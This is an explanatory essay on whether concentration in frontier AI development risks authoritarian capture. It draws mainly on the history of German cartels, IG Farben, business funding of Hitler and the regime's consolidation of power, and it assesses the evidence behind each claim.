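# Concentration of frontier AI development and the risk of authoritarian capture

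## What concentration and authoritarian capture mean

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Frontier AI developers, which train models at or near that level, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and several Chinese companies train models that are nearly as capable. In the 1930s and 1940s, American politicians and lawyers argued that an industry in so few hands endangers democracy, because its owners may grow strong enough to direct the government, or a ruler may need to control only a few firms to control everything they make. Whether this argument applies to AI depends partly on whether it was right about the regimes that prompted it.

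Concentration is the degree to which a few organizations hold most of an industry's output, capacity or capability. Authoritarian capture is a ruler taking control of an industry, or an industry's leaders taking control of the state, in order to escape democratic limits. Those limits rest on democratic oversight, which is the power of legislatures, courts, regulators, the press and voters to see what an organization does and to stop it. Because capture requires the aim of escaping democratic limits, a parliament that nationalizes a railway but leaves courts and voters free to object has not committed it, and neither has a company that lobbies for a tax break.

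### Roosevelt's message and the Kilgore hearings

In an April 1938 message to Congress on monopoly, President Franklin Roosevelt wrote that events abroad had shown that a democracy is not safe if its people let private power grow stronger than the state. He called ownership of the government by a controlling private power the essence of fascism. His statistics were about the United States, where 0.1 percent of the corporations that reported to the tax authorities in 1935 owned 52 percent of the assets of the whole group. He gave no evidence on how companies in Germany or Italy had behaved. He asked for fairly little: more money for antitrust enforcement (action against monopolies and price fixing), closer scrutiny of mergers, controls on bank holding companies, and at least $500,000 for a study of economic concentration. TIME reported that the message was notable mainly for its mild tone.

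In October 1942 the Senate authorized Harley Kilgore, a Democrat from West Virginia, to investigate how the United States was mobilizing its technology. This wartime inquiry also produced evidence about foreign companies. *Senator Harley M. Kilgore and Japan's World War II Business Practices* (Maddox, 1996) recounts how it led his subcommittee to international cartels. The Senate Subcommittee on War Mobilization held five days of hearings on cartels between August 29 and September 13, 1944, recorded in *Scientific and Technical Mobilization* (1944), and published its findings in *Cartels and National Security* (1944).

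The subcommittee heard, for example, that in 1938 Universal Oil Products, an American refining research company, sold a Japanese firm its processes for making a component of high-octane aviation fuel. The following year the company ran what amounted to a school for Japanese technicians, and 11 of the 35 people who attended came from the Japanese army and navy. The testimony that Maddox describes is good evidence that a business contract strengthened a militarist state, but it has little bearing on how the military came to dominate Japan's government.

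Kilgore nevertheless went much further, later concluding that the cartels' "funds and influence made possible Nazi seizure of power" (quoted in Crane 2023, *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*). Wendell Berge, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, made an even broader claim in *Cartels* (1946), where he called cartels "private governments" and described totalitarianism as the ultimate outcome of the cartel system. Both men had a domestic cause to advance. Kilgore was collecting material for anti-cartel legislation, according to TIME's *The Uncooked Octopus*, and Crane observes that some of the official rhetoric about German cartels aimed to rouse opposition to cartels at home. These motives are a reason to check the two men's claims against the work of business historians, though they don't make the claims wrong.

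### Cartels, combines and monopolies

A cartel is an agreement among separate firms to fix prices, output or markets. The Post War World Council's *International Cartels and World Peace* (1944), which condenses a study Corwin Edwards wrote for Kilgore's subcommittee, describes how such agreements worked. Some were formal associations, such as the European steel cartel of the late 1920s, which set a total tonnage every quarter, divided it among national groups and fined those that exceeded their quotas. Others consisted of patent licenses. General Electric and the German firm Krupp remained separate companies but pooled their patents on tungsten carbide, a very hard material for cutting tools. General Electric gained control of the American price, which rose as high as $453 a pound, while one of its own engineers put the manufacturing cost at about $8.

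A combine is a group of companies under common ownership or control. The best-known examples are the zaibatsu, the family-controlled groups that dominated Japanese industry and finance before 1945. A monopoly is a firm that supplies a whole market, or so much of it that rivals barely constrain its prices.

Writers of the 1940s used these words loosely. Edwards counted the combine as one kind of cartel, and much of the literature still calls the German chemical company IG Farben a cartel. Crane (2018), in *Antitrust and Democracy*, points out that the label stopped being accurate in 1925. Bayer, BASF and Agfa formed a pool in 1904 to coordinate prices, research and investment, and a rival pool formed around Hoechst that year. The two pools joined in 1916, and in 1925 their members merged into a single corporation, which left no separate firms to collude.

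The terms for undoing concentration follow the same distinction. Deconcentration means splitting large firms or combines into independent companies. Decartelization means dissolving and banning cartels, although the American occupiers of Germany after 1945 also used the word for their whole program, including breakups.

### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in a market:

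HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's share in percent and n is the number of firms. Ten firms with 10 percent each score 10 × 10² = 1,000, three equal firms score about 3,333, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. For equal firms, the formula reduces to 10,000 divided by n. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms. Four firms with 25 percent each score 2,500, but if one has 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each, the score is 5,200, slightly more than the 5,000 for two equal firms.

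The index does not measure agreements between firms. If nine equal companies merge, the score jumps from about 1,111 to 10,000, and Crane reckons that the chemical merger of 1925 would have produced the maximum score in many branches of the German industry. But the companies involved had been coordinating their prices for years, so the index would show a sudden change in 1925 even though much of the competition had ended long before. Roosevelt's message raised a related problem, that shared financial control can link companies that look independent.

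The score also depends on how the analyst defines the market. IG Farben held nearly all of some German chemical markets but a far smaller share of German industry. For AI, the analyst also has to choose what to measure, because shares of users, revenue, computing capacity and model capability can differ.

### Size, market power and collusion

Complaints about "big business" often confuse size, market power and collusion, which can exist separately. Size is the scale of an organization's workforce, revenue and assets. Market power is the ability to set prices or terms without losing much business to rivals. Collusion is coordination between firms that would otherwise compete.

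IG Farben shows why the difference between size and market power matters. Crane notes that it was smaller than General Motors, US Steel and Standard Oil, so size alone cannot explain why it became so useful to a dictator. By the late 1930s it made all of Germany's synthetic rubber and 88 percent of its magnesium. Crane thinks size and market power both mattered. With about 120,000 employees and several newspapers, the firm reached deep into German society, as a large company in a competitive industry could also have done. Its market power let one board steer an entire industry. Crane cautions that this reading of a single case may not generalize.

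Collusion, market power and sheer size require different remedies. Governments can address collusion by banning cartels, with fines or prison terms for violations, which leaves every firm intact. They can address market power by blocking mergers or splitting up the dominant firm. Neither measure addresses the size of a huge company that has strong rivals. For that, the options are to limit size itself or to regulate how large companies use their money and media holdings in politics.

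Breaking up a company may achieve little if the problem is collusion between firms. When IG Farben was split up after the Second World War, its successors included Bayer, BASF and Hoechst, which had belonged to the pools of 1904. The split could restore competition only if something also stopped the new firms from pooling again.

It can be hard to tell whether companies are doing joint research or dividing a market, and American law treats joint research more leniently. In 1930 IG Farben and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a joint research company under an arrangement that involved both. Standard Oil had to hand over its patents and know-how on buna, a synthetic rubber, while IG Farben had no matching duty. Crane concludes that the arrangement delayed American development of buna by several years. AI developers that agreed to share research would face the same question about their cooperation.

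### Two directions of capture

Industry can capture the state when company leaders gain control over government decisions and use it to escape oversight. The state can also capture industry when rulers take command of firms and turn them against the remaining checks on their power. Roosevelt feared both, and his message warned that private concentration would lead either to business control of the government or to a matching growth of government power. Senator Estes Kefauver made a similar prediction in 1950 while sponsoring a stricter merger law. In a speech quoted by Crane, he told the Senate that concentration ends either in a fascist state or in nationalization, followed by socialism or communism.

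American officials described German industry both as dominating the state and as serving it, without always noticing the difference. The Decartelization Branch of the US military government wrote in 1946 that the largest combines had been "in effect an industrial dictatorship," capable of reorganizing the German state. Thurman Arnold, Berge's predecessor at the Antitrust Division, had written in 1943 that Germany's centralized industry became the tool of a dictator who no longer cared about private profit. Crane quotes both statements, which could apply to different years but cannot both be right about who was in charge at the same time.

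Sometimes the state and the cartel both gained. Soon after the Nazis took power, German aluminum producers told the international aluminum cartel that they would no longer accept its limits on their output. According to the Post War World Council, Edwards thought the German government was behind the demand. The other members agreed once the Germans promised to offset any increase in exports with equal imports. The deal gave the German state its aluminum and let the cartel keep its prices in other markets.

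The direction of capture determines who can act as a check. A strong state with honest regulators is the natural protection against a company that threatens to dominate the government, but it may offer no protection against a ruler, because the ruler appoints the regulators. Tighter government control of AI developers could therefore reduce the danger from a company's executives while increasing the danger from a president or prime minister. Crane argues that ordinary competition law, if Germany had had it, would have prohibited both the pools of 1904 and the merger of 1925, but that no domestic law could realistically have restrained IG Farben once the firm and the regime had grown together. On this account, antitrust law has to be applied before that happens.

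### Three stages of taking power

An authoritarian leader has to reach office, consolidate power by removing the remaining checks, and use that power. Historians date the end of Hitler's rise to office to January 30, 1933, when he became chancellor. Consolidation took longer. The Nazis at first held only three of eleven cabinet posts, and Crane dates Hitler's full dictatorship to August 1934, when soldiers had to swear an oath of allegiance to him personally. The use of power for war or repression overlaps with consolidation, since a regime can arrest its opponents while still securing its position.

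Prosecutors at Nuremberg made a similar division in their case against Gustav Krupp, the head of the armaments firm. They put his help in consolidating Nazi control under a separate heading, limited to the period after the party took office (reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nuremberg Trial Defendants*).

A claim about industry's role in an authoritarian takeover can be true of the consolidation of power but false of the rise to office. Crane's *Fascism and Monopoly* concludes that German big business mostly did not support Hitler before he became chancellor, but that extreme industrial concentration helped him consolidate power afterward. If that is right, Kilgore was wrong about the Nazi rise, but a narrower claim about consolidation in 1933 and 1934 still stands. Party donations and election results bear on the rise to office, while studying consolidation requires evidence of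 how, and how quickly, a ruler gained command of institutions that could have resisted.

Much of the evidence in Edwards's study concerns preparation for war. A cartel arrangement left Dow Chemical as the only American producer of magnesium, a light metal used in aircraft, and the Aluminum Company of America pressed Dow to keep the price high so that magnesium would not displace aluminum. In 1938 Germany produced 12,000 tons of magnesium and the United States 2,400, according to the Post War World Council. Such figures support the charge that cartels left the United States badly prepared, but they are weak evidence that concentration produces dictatorship, because democracies also concentrate industry for war. Crane records that Roosevelt's administration granted companies immunity from the antitrust laws during the Second World War and suspended more than thirty antitrust cases.

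## Whether big business brought Hitler to power

Kilgore's claim that cartel money made the Nazi seizure of power possible concerns the years before January 30, 1933, when President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor. Many early postwar writers agreed with Kilgore. Courts at Nuremberg had convicted the steel magnate Friedrich Flick and several IG Farben executives, and these writers assumed that major German firms had also financed the party's rise. The Yale historian Henry Turner challenged that view from the late 1960s, and most historians came to agree with him after his *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* appeared in 1985. The dispute continues partly because companies kept many political payments out of their books.

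### Thyssen, Kirdorf and the Düsseldorf speech

Two well-known industrialists did back Hitler early. Fritz Thyssen, heir to a steel fortune, gave the party money in 1923, and the coal magnate Emil Kirdorf became a supporter in 1927, when he was about eighty. Schönbach (2024), in *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists*, accepts a story that Kirdorf rescued the party that year with 100,000 marks, equal to its estimated annual budget. Schönbach counts three independent sources for the story, but two of them, Joseph Goebbels and Albert Speer, heard it from Hitler, so only two sources are independent. Even if the story is true, the money brought no quick success, since the Nazis won just 2.6 percent of the vote in the 1928 national election.

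Hitler's speech to about 650 members of the Industry Club in Düsseldorf in January 1932 is weak evidence for large donations. Thyssen, who had arranged the meeting, wrote in his memoir *I Paid Hitler* (1941) that large contributions from heavy industry followed, as Crane recounts. But Thyssen had fallen out with Hitler before he published, and Turner doubted that much of the memoir was authentic. Otto Dietrich, the Nazi press chief, also described the speech as a triumph in 1934, but in 1955 he wrote that a collection at the door had raised only insignificant sums. Turner trusted the second account, though a reviewer of his book in The New York Review of Books noted that by the 1950s Dietrich may have had his own reasons for playing down the businessmen's enthusiasm. *Tim Wu's Bad History* (Stapp, 2019) quotes the historian Richard Evans, who found that nobody followed up the speech with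 a fundraising campaign among industrialists.

### Turner's reply

Turner did not deny that some businessmen gave Hitler money, but he argued that most of big business's political money in the last years of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy before Hitler, went to the Nazis' conservative opponents. In the 1932 presidential election, most of the business community supported Hindenburg against Hitler. Stapp quotes the biographer Volker Ullrich as saying that prominent industrialists such as Gustav Krupp and IG Farben's Carl Duisberg gave several million marks to Hindenburg's campaign. Some companies paid the Nazis smaller amounts as a hedge, and an IG Farben executive at Nuremberg called these payments "insurance premiums."

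According to Turner, the Nazis raised most of their own money. They collected dues and street donations, charged admission to speeches, and sold their stormtroopers equipment such as brass knuckles and first aid kits. Turner found in Prussian police files that a single meeting in 1930 made a profit of 10,000 marks, about half of what an ordinary party spent on an entire campaign. The Nazis also had business donors, but many were managers and executives from smaller firms.

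According to Crane, Turner thought small businessmen gave Hitler more support because they felt trapped between the cartels and monopolies on one side and the labor unions on the other. If so, concentration may have helped the Nazis by angering the people it hurt, even if no large company wanted that result. The party's 1920 program called for nationalizing trusts and leasing department stores cheaply to small shopkeepers. Turner's evidence concerns who supported the party and does not establish how many of them would have supported it in a less concentrated economy.

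Turner also held that historians must show which people acted, and how, before blaming something as abstract as "monopoly capital." This strict standard of proof works well against the charge that industrialists conspired to install Hitler. It is less suited to the claim that a concentrated economy made dictatorship easier, which could be true even if every industrialist had voted against him. Crane makes this point in defending his own thesis.

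### The coal levy

American occupation officials alleged that Kirdorf had used his influence in the coal cartel to collect a levy for the Nazis on every ton of coal. Turner dismissed the levy as a myth. Schönbach has since cited a September 1930 letter, from the files of the Ruhr coal owners' association, that describes a levy of 12 pfennigs a ton. The money went into a secret political fund, which Schönbach estimates took in more than 10 million marks a year.

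Some of this money reached the Nazis. August Heinrichsbauer, a lobbyist for the industry, later wrote that regular subsidies began in the spring of 1931. That June the association's managing director reported that Alfred Hugenberg, leader of the conservative German National People's Party, had complained about the association's large donations to Hitler. The levy was real, but it paid for a general political fund, and Schönbach concedes that the Nazis' share can no longer be determined.

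Schönbach adds up the traceable payments from Ruhr industry to the Nazi party in 1932 and arrives at 665,000 marks. The largest item, 185,800 marks from the industrialist Otto Wolff, comes from Wolff's own list, dated October 1933, when a businessman had good reason to claim that he had supported the party early. The total equals 34 percent of the 1.92 million marks that the party's national leadership received from membership dues, but about 2 percent of the 34 million marks that Schönbach estimates the whole party spent that year.

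Schönbach believes the documented payments are only a small part of what business gave, because ordinary Germans could not have supplied the rest of the party's income during a depression. But he counts only dues and outside donors as significant sources of income, leaving out the admission fees and street collections that Turner documented. His archival work makes it hard to maintain that the Ruhr gave the Nazis almost nothing, but it does not show that the party would have failed without the Ruhr's money.

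### Business and the collapse of the republic

*Path Dependence*, a chapter on German business from 1918 to 1933, calls big business's direct role in Hitler's appointment "negligible" but its part in the collapse of the economy and of democracy "considerable." In January 1933, opposition from large landowners weakened Chancellor Kurt von Schleicher's standing with President Hindenburg, which gave the former chancellor Franz von Papen his chance to persuade Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. But industrialists had spent years attacking the eight-hour day, state arbitration of wages and public spending, and they had no program that could win a majority of voters.

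In this account, concentration did mainly economic harm. Cartels set prices high enough for their least efficient members to survive, which held down demand when the country had too much industrial capacity. Mergers were supposed to cut costs, but companies were slow to close overlapping operations. The chapter thus somewhat supports the idea that concentration weakened the republic by making the economy less able to adapt. It cannot show how much, since many other things also damaged the German economy in those years.

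Concentration does not predict the politics of individual firms very well. United Steelworks made 43 percent of German crude steel by the late 1920s, and its leaders Thyssen and, at times, Albert Vögler were among the industrialists most hostile to the republic. Yet Duisberg of IG Farben, another dominant firm, was a leader of the moderates.

### The meeting of February 20, 1933

Three weeks after Hitler became chancellor, Hermann Göring invited leading industrialists, 27 by Ullrich's count, to his official residence in Berlin. Hitler told them that private enterprise was incompatible with democracy. Göring then asked for money for the election of March 5, which he said would "surely be the last one for the next 10 years," and probably for the next hundred. Hjalmar Schacht, a former president of Germany's central bank, requested three million Reichsmarks, three quarters for the Nazis and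 the rest for their nationalist allies.

The industrialists agreed to pay. IG Farben contributed 400,000 Reichsmarks on February 27, apparently the largest single gift. According to Stapp, the organizers secured only about two million before the election.

The historian Thomas Childers describes the collection as closer to political extortion than to enthusiastic support. But the steel executive Fritz Springorum, who was there, wrote in a letter the next day, which Schönbach cites, that Hitler had probably won the "complete approval" of everyone present. Both could be right, since men who liked the speech may still have felt unable to refuse to contribute. Either way, they had heard from Göring that the election they were paying for might be the last for a very long time.

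It is hard to tell how much the money mattered, because by the time the Nazis won 44 percent of the vote on March 5, Göring controlled the Prussian police and the government had suspended civil liberties and cracked down on the Communists. The donations therefore came while Hitler was consolidating his power.

### What investors thought a Nazi connection was worth

Share prices provide evidence that does not rely on memoirs. In *Betting on Hitler* (2008), the economic historians Ferguson and Voth tested whether investors valued companies with Nazi ties more highly once Hitler took office. They used an event study, which compares the share prices of companies exposed to an event with those of other companies over the same period. If the two groups moved together before the event and diverged afterward, the gap is an estimate of how much investors thought the exposure was worth.

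Ferguson and Voth listed businessmen, including the donors of February 20, who had given money to the party, to Hitler or to Göring. They also listed those who had given political support at a crucial moment, such as by signing a petition that urged Hindenburg to appoint Hitler or by belonging to one of two circles that advised the Nazis on economic policy. They then looked up every seat these men held in 1932 on a company's executive board or on its supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives. A company counted as connected if at least one of the men sat on either board.

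Ferguson and Voth found that 115 of the 751 firms in their sample from the Berlin stock exchange, about one in seven, were connected to the Nazi Party. These firms were on average five times as valuable as the others and made up 56 percent of the sample by market value. Ferguson and Voth conclude that business was closer to the party than recent historians had accepted.

The 56 percent does not mean that more than half of German business supported Hitler before he took office. A giant company counted as connected if even one board member was, whatever his colleagues thought, and 23 of the 115 firms qualified only through the February 20 meeting, when Hitler was already chancellor.

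The main comparison runs from January 10, when few people expected Hitler to become chancellor, to March 10, a few days after the election. In simplified form, Ferguson and Voth estimated this equation:

rᵢ = α + βNᵢ + γXᵢ + εᵢ

Here rᵢ is the return on company i's shares, the natural logarithm of the March price divided by the January price. Nᵢ is 1 for a connected company and 0 for any other. Xᵢ stands for other characteristics, such as market value and dividend yield, α is a constant, and εᵢ is the part of the return the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient β is the extra return associated with a Nazi connection.

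Connected shares rose by about 7.2 percent and unconnected shares by 0.2 percent. Controlling for market value and dividends raised the estimated gap to 8.4 percent, and Ferguson and Voth summarize their results as an excess return of 5 to 8 percent. They found no significant difference between the groups from November to January, before Hitler's appointment. Most of the gap emerged between February 10 and March 10, as investors saw that this government would last longer than its predecessors.

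The extra return could also have come from investors buying shares in arms suppliers, many of which had Nazi ties, because they expected Hitler to rearm Germany. Ferguson and Voth tested this using an army list from the late 1920s of firms important for weapons production. Controlling for the firms on that list barely changed the result. When they instead controlled for whole industries related to arms, such as steel and chemicals, the extra return fell to 4.5 percent, so rearmament may account for part of it. They still found 5.7 percent with a much stricter definition of a Nazi connection, which left out several disputed businessmen and the firms tied only to the February 20 meeting.

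The potential gains were far larger than the donations. IG Farben's market value rose by 12 percent to 1,190 million Reichsmarks. Based on the estimated average effect of a Nazi connection, 86 million of that increase came from the company's connection, over 200 times what it gave. The gain was on paper and reflected what investors expected. Ferguson and Voth leave open how many of the connections later proved valuable and how the party rewarded its supporters.

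The extra return is also weak evidence about how Hitler reached office. Investors would have paid more for his friends' companies in February 1933 whether or not those friends had helped him get there. The gap between connected firms and the rest could reflect either hope that the regime would favor the former or fear that it would harm the latter.

Political connections can affect share prices in a democracy too. When Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party in 2001, the party lost control of the US Senate, and shares in companies that had donated heavily to Republicans fell. Ferguson and Voth calculate that the loss equaled about 0.8 percent of American GDP, close to the 0.7 percent of German GDP that connected firms gained in early 1933. The German gain was much larger as a share of the stock market, at 5.8 percent against 0.7 percent for the American loss.

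Ferguson and Voth did not set out to test the effect of concentration, and their results provide little evidence about it. They checked whether the extra return depended on a company's size and found no clear pattern. The extra return was somewhat smaller among the most valuable fifth of companies than among the rest, but larger among the 200 biggest industrial firms by assets. Neither comparison measures market power. To test the effect of concentration, they would have needed to check whether connections were worth more in industries that a few firms controlled.

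The evidence that concentrated industry brought Hitler to power is weak. The documented payments from the Ruhr in 1932 were small compared with the party's spending, and IG Farben's most prominent figure backed Hitler's opponent. The evidence that industry paid once Hitler held office is much stronger. In one evening, Schacht asked industrialists for three million Reichsmarks, more than four times what Schönbach can trace from the Ruhr in all of 1932, and they agreed. This order of events suggests that holding office gave Hitler access to big business's money, rather than the other way around. It is also consistent with Crane's narrower claim that concentration helped him consolidate power, because Schacht could reach much of German heavy industry by addressing about two dozen men in one room.

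## How concentrated industry helped the Nazi regime consolidate power

By the time Hitler became chancellor, German companies had spent half a century agreeing on prices and dividing up markets, usually with the approval of the courts. Crane argues that this industrial structure made it easier for Hitler to turn a coalition government into a dictatorship between January 1933 and August 1934. He leaves aside how much moral blame the industrialists deserve. He identifies five mechanisms, some of which depend on large companies, some on monopolies and one on agreements among many firms. The evidence for them varies in quality.

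### The growth of cartels and the making of IG Farben

Crane, drawing on the American occupiers' reports, cites a German historian's estimate that German firms had 4 cartel agreements in 1865, 70 in 1887, 300 at the turn of the century, 600 by 1911, 1,000 in 1922 and 2,100 in 1930. Other estimates differ widely. One puts the total at 3,000 in 1925, while Turner counted more than 1,500 in industry alone by that year. They all point to rapid growth, but a porcelain cartel has the same weight as a coal cartel in a count of agreements.

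Cartels tend to fall apart because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others. German courts made them more stable by enforcing the agreements as contracts. In 1888 the Bavarian Supreme Court held that prudent businessmen in a depressed industry ought to agree on how to run it. In 1897 the German Supreme Court upheld an agreement among Saxon wood pulp makers, accepting that firms may need such arrangements to escape ruinous competition. That same year, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a group of railroads.

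During the First World War the German government went further and forced firms to join cartels, which it used to manage prices and production quotas. A decree of 1923 allowed members to leave a cartel for good cause and placed cartels under government supervision. But officials rarely used these powers, and the decree also explicitly recognized cartels in law. Many cartels were struggling after the war, and in several industries bankers helped the members merge instead.

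IG Farben was the most important result. Bayer had modeled its 1904 pool on the American trusts, and in 1916 it combined with a second chemical pool because they expected tough foreign competition after the war. In 1925 the firms merged into a single corporation with about 140,000 shareholders. Crane records that agreements made the following year gave it control of the German explosives industry. By the late 1930s it made all of Germany's lubricating oils, 90 percent of its plastics, 75 percent of its nitrogen and 64 percent of its explosives. It also controlled synthetic rubber and magnesium. Those shares include several years of growth under the Nazis, so they may overstate the firm's dominance in 1933. But the merger came more than seven years before Hitler took office, so the Nazis cannot have created the chemical monopoly.

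### Monopoly profits in exchange for political support

A monopoly earns more than it would with strong rivals, and it may lose that extra income if a new government turns against it. Crane argues that Germany's dominant companies therefore had the money to support Hitler in 1933 and a strong reason to do so. In return, the regime could protect their markets and order weapons from them. He calls the exchange a Faustian bargain because it drew in executives who did not much like the Nazis.

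Hitler still needed votes from the Catholic Center Party and the conservatives to pass the Enabling Act of March 23, 1933, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. He also lacked supreme command of the army, which Hindenburg held until his death in August 1934. In the meantime, company donations gave the Nazis money from outside the government. About a month after the February 20 meeting, Krupp led another collection that raised millions of marks from some twenty large industrial firms.

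Crane explains why dominant firms are prone to such bargains using a theory from the economist Luigi Zingales. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle," named after the family that ruled Florence, in which money buys political power and political power makes more money. Market power feeds this circle by making a firm better able to influence politics, since officials are more likely to believe a promise of future jobs from a company that will clearly still be around. It also makes influence more necessary, because the firm has more reason to fear that the government will take its profits away.

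One of Zingales's examples is the English East India Company, which received a 15-year monopoly in 1600. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the rival's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in return for a renewed monopoly. It kept the last part of its monopoly, the tea trade, until 1833 through further lobbying and bribes.

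The German case fits only half of this circle well. The companies did pay, and Crane points to their soaring profits in the later years of the regime. But they gained little political power and could not freely use what they earned. The regime capped dividends, raised the tax on corporate profits from 20 percent in 1935 to 55 percent in 1942, and controlled access to materials, machinery and labor (Hayes, 2008, *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*). Firms built up large reserves partly because of these limits. Unlike the East India Company, which could buy a renewal of its privileges, German firms were paying a government that could change the terms whenever it liked.

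It is also unclear how much the money helped Hitler consolidate power. Donations could pay for an election campaign, but they don't explain why the Center Party voted for the Enabling Act.

### Companies as administrators and propagandists

In early 1933 the Nazis did not fully control the civil service or the army, and the Catholic Church answered to Rome and largely opposed their ideology. A large company had fewer internal checks than the government or the army, so once its top managers decided to cooperate, they could direct thousands of employees across the country. Crane argues that this let the regime carry out its policies through companies before it had a reliable administration of its own.

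On May 1, 1933, IG Farben lined up its plant workers to hear Nazi speeches and chant Nazi slogans. By August, Krupp required all its factory workers to give the Nazi salute and dismissed those who refused. Large companies also removed Jewish managers and turned production toward rearmament. Some executives received government titles and ran whole industries from their own offices. The head of IG Farben became National Deputy for Chemicals, and the chairman of the coal cartels' coordinating body ran the coal industry through the offices of the Ruhr coal syndicate. A US War Department study concluded that the Nazis never built an economic administration independent of the dominant firms and were "helpless" without them.

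Much of this came too late to explain how Hitler consolidated power. In his earlier paper, Crane finds that IG Farben at first resisted becoming a Nazi company and that its managers did not come around until the mid-1930s. He dates its close ties with the armed forces to 1935 and 1936, when Hitler was already a dictator. The War Department study describes how the regime ran its economy. Even if the regime depended on companies to make steel, it may not have needed them to crush its opponents.

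The rallies and compulsory salutes fall in the right period, but a large employer with strong rivals could have imposed them too. Market power probably mattered more for specialists. Crane cites Zingales's point that monopolists have power over the market for particular skills, and a chemist who lost a job at IG Farben would have had few other places to work in Germany.

### Cartels as instruments of state control

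To last, a cartel must monitor what its members produce and charge, and be able to punish cheating. A government that takes over a cartel therefore acquires a working system for controlling an industry.

The Nazis began bringing cartels under state control on July 15, 1933, with two decrees. One amended the 1923 decree so that the minister of economics controlled the cancellation of cartel agreements. The other let the minister create compulsory cartels and force outsiders to join existing ones. The regime later used both kinds of cartel to control prices, production and raw materials. A decree of November 12, 1936, made the cartels part of the state's administrative hierarchy. Administrative groups kept non-public registers of each cartel's members, territory and duties, and had to report any plans to regulate a market. Officials now used agreements that businessmen had made for their own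 benefit to transmit government orders and monitor the businesses involved.

This is the best documented of the five mechanisms, because the decrees themselves established the powers. It also depends least on big companies. Many of the cartels included scores of small and medium-sized firms, and Crane concludes that the regime's leverage came more from a culture of collusion than from corporate size. Having more firms would therefore not have prevented it. An industry of fifty equal firms has an HHI of only 200, which suggests strong competition, but if all fifty belong to one cartel, a minister can control them through a single office. Splitting every firm in two would lower the HHI to 100 and leave the cartel in place.

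Hitler already dominated parliament when he used the cartels to extend his control over the economy, so the decrees can't explain that dominance. By July 15, the Enabling Act had been in force for almost four months, and the government had abolished all parties except the Nazis the day before. Control over the economy could still have helped him consolidate power, because he did not yet command the army. Crane thinks that Hitler arguably gained full control over industry before he commanded the army.

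### National champions and foreign rivals

A national champion is a company that dominates its home market and that its government supports as an instrument of foreign policy. Crane argues that the Nazi regime used such companies, and their agreements with foreign companies, to hold back the development of military technology abroad.

IG Farben and Standard Oil set up a joint research company in 1930, following talks about synthetic fuel that began in 1925. They later extended the partnership to buna, a synthetic rubber, and Standard Oil expected that IG Farben might eventually help it enter the market. But according to Crane, IG Farben stalled as Germany rearmed, so Standard Oil put off Goodyear and Dow Chemical when they asked for licenses to make synthetic rubber. In 1939 IG Farben transferred its American buna patents to Standard Oil, but the German government insisted that IG Farben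 withhold its production know-how. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, supplies of natural rubber from Southeast Asia faltered, and American scientists had to work out the production process largely on their own.

The regime made the same use of Siemens's market agreements with Bendix on automatic pilots and with the Beryllium Corporation on beryllium, a light metal. These arrangements gave Germany a military advantage, but it is hard to see how they helped Hitler gain power at home. He already ruled unopposed when American companies were waiting for IG Farben's know-how, and some of the arrangements, including the one with Standard Oil, began as commercial deals before 1933. The most plausible link to domestic politics is that companies with strategic products stood to gain the most from rearmament and so had more reason to support the regime early.

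### The loss of checks inside companies

Large companies often have internal checks, such as boards that question executives and committees that share decisions. Crane argues that these checks weakened as firms became part of the Nazi state, extending dictatorship from politics into business. In 1937 and 1938, IG Farben absorbed 46 separate subsidiaries, reduced the number of board members and moved most of its central committee's powers to its president. It also stopped circulating minutes widely and denied board members access to financial reports.

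The Krupp family largely controlled its firm, but outside directors had some influence. After wartime disputes among the managers, Alfried Krupp asked Hitler to reorganize the company by decree, arguing that responsibility should rest with one person. The decree of November 12, 1943, known as the Lex Krupp, gave the family complete control by letting the owner turn the company into a family enterprise with its own rules of succession.

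This is the weakest of the five mechanisms as an explanation of how Hitler consolidated power. IG Farben reorganized about three years after soldiers swore loyalty to him, and the Krupp decree came nine years after. Both look like results of dictatorship, and Alfried Krupp also had an obvious family interest in making his request. The changes could still have made the regime harder to challenge later, because a director who cannot see a company's accounts will find it hard to object to what the company is doing.

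### Whether a less concentrated economy would have resisted

Crane thinks that if the German economy had been much less concentrated in 1933, bargains trading political support for favors would have been much harder to strike and enforce. Some small firms would still have wanted them, but a small company in a competitive market has little to offer a ruler who wants to centralize power. The regime would also have had less to offer in return, because guaranteeing a small firm monopoly profits would have required suppressing many competitors, who could have fought back economically and politically.

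This is plausible for the deal with IG Farben, but the decrees of July 1933 may have given the regime a way around the obstacle. By making a cartel compulsory, the minister could let every firm in an industry charge higher prices at its customers' expense, without suppressing any firm. If German companies had been smaller but the courts the same, there would probably still have been many cartels for the regime to take over. Removing that danger would have required a law against collusion as well as smaller firms.

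The effect on Hitler's popular support is also uncertain. Small businessmen were more sympathetic to him than large ones, so an economy with more of them might have given him more willing partners. But the historian George Hallgarten, whom Crane quotes, thought that economic concentration and the pressure it put on small competitors had helped create a mass fascist movement. If he was right, fewer small businessmen would have had a reason to support Hitler in a less concentrated economy.

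Crane concedes that the Nazis might have been able to cartelize the whole economy from scratch, but says the existing cartels greatly sped up their takeover. He is probably right, though he does not estimate how much time they saved. The regime could create economic organizations quickly when it wanted to. In 1934 Schacht forced reluctant companies to finance Brabag, a new synthetic fuel producer, and in 1937 the regime founded the state-owned Hermann-Göring-Werke on iron ore fields it had taken from the steel industry. Speed matters most while opponents can still organize, so a two-year delay in gaining control of industry might have made a difference in 1933, but much less of one in 1938.

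### Coercion and choice

If companies cooperated because they feared the regime, monopoly profits may have had little influence on their decision. Historians disagree about how much freedom companies had. *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (Buchheim and Scherner, 2006) argues that firms had ample freedom to decide what to produce and where to invest, despite rationing and licensing. Even for war-related projects, the state generally offered them a choice of contracts instead of using force, partly because officials believed that private property encouraged efficiency. In the essay collection *German Industry in the Nazi Period*, Buchheim likewise reports that companies kept a high degree of autonomy and that the Nazis did not create a centrally planned economy.

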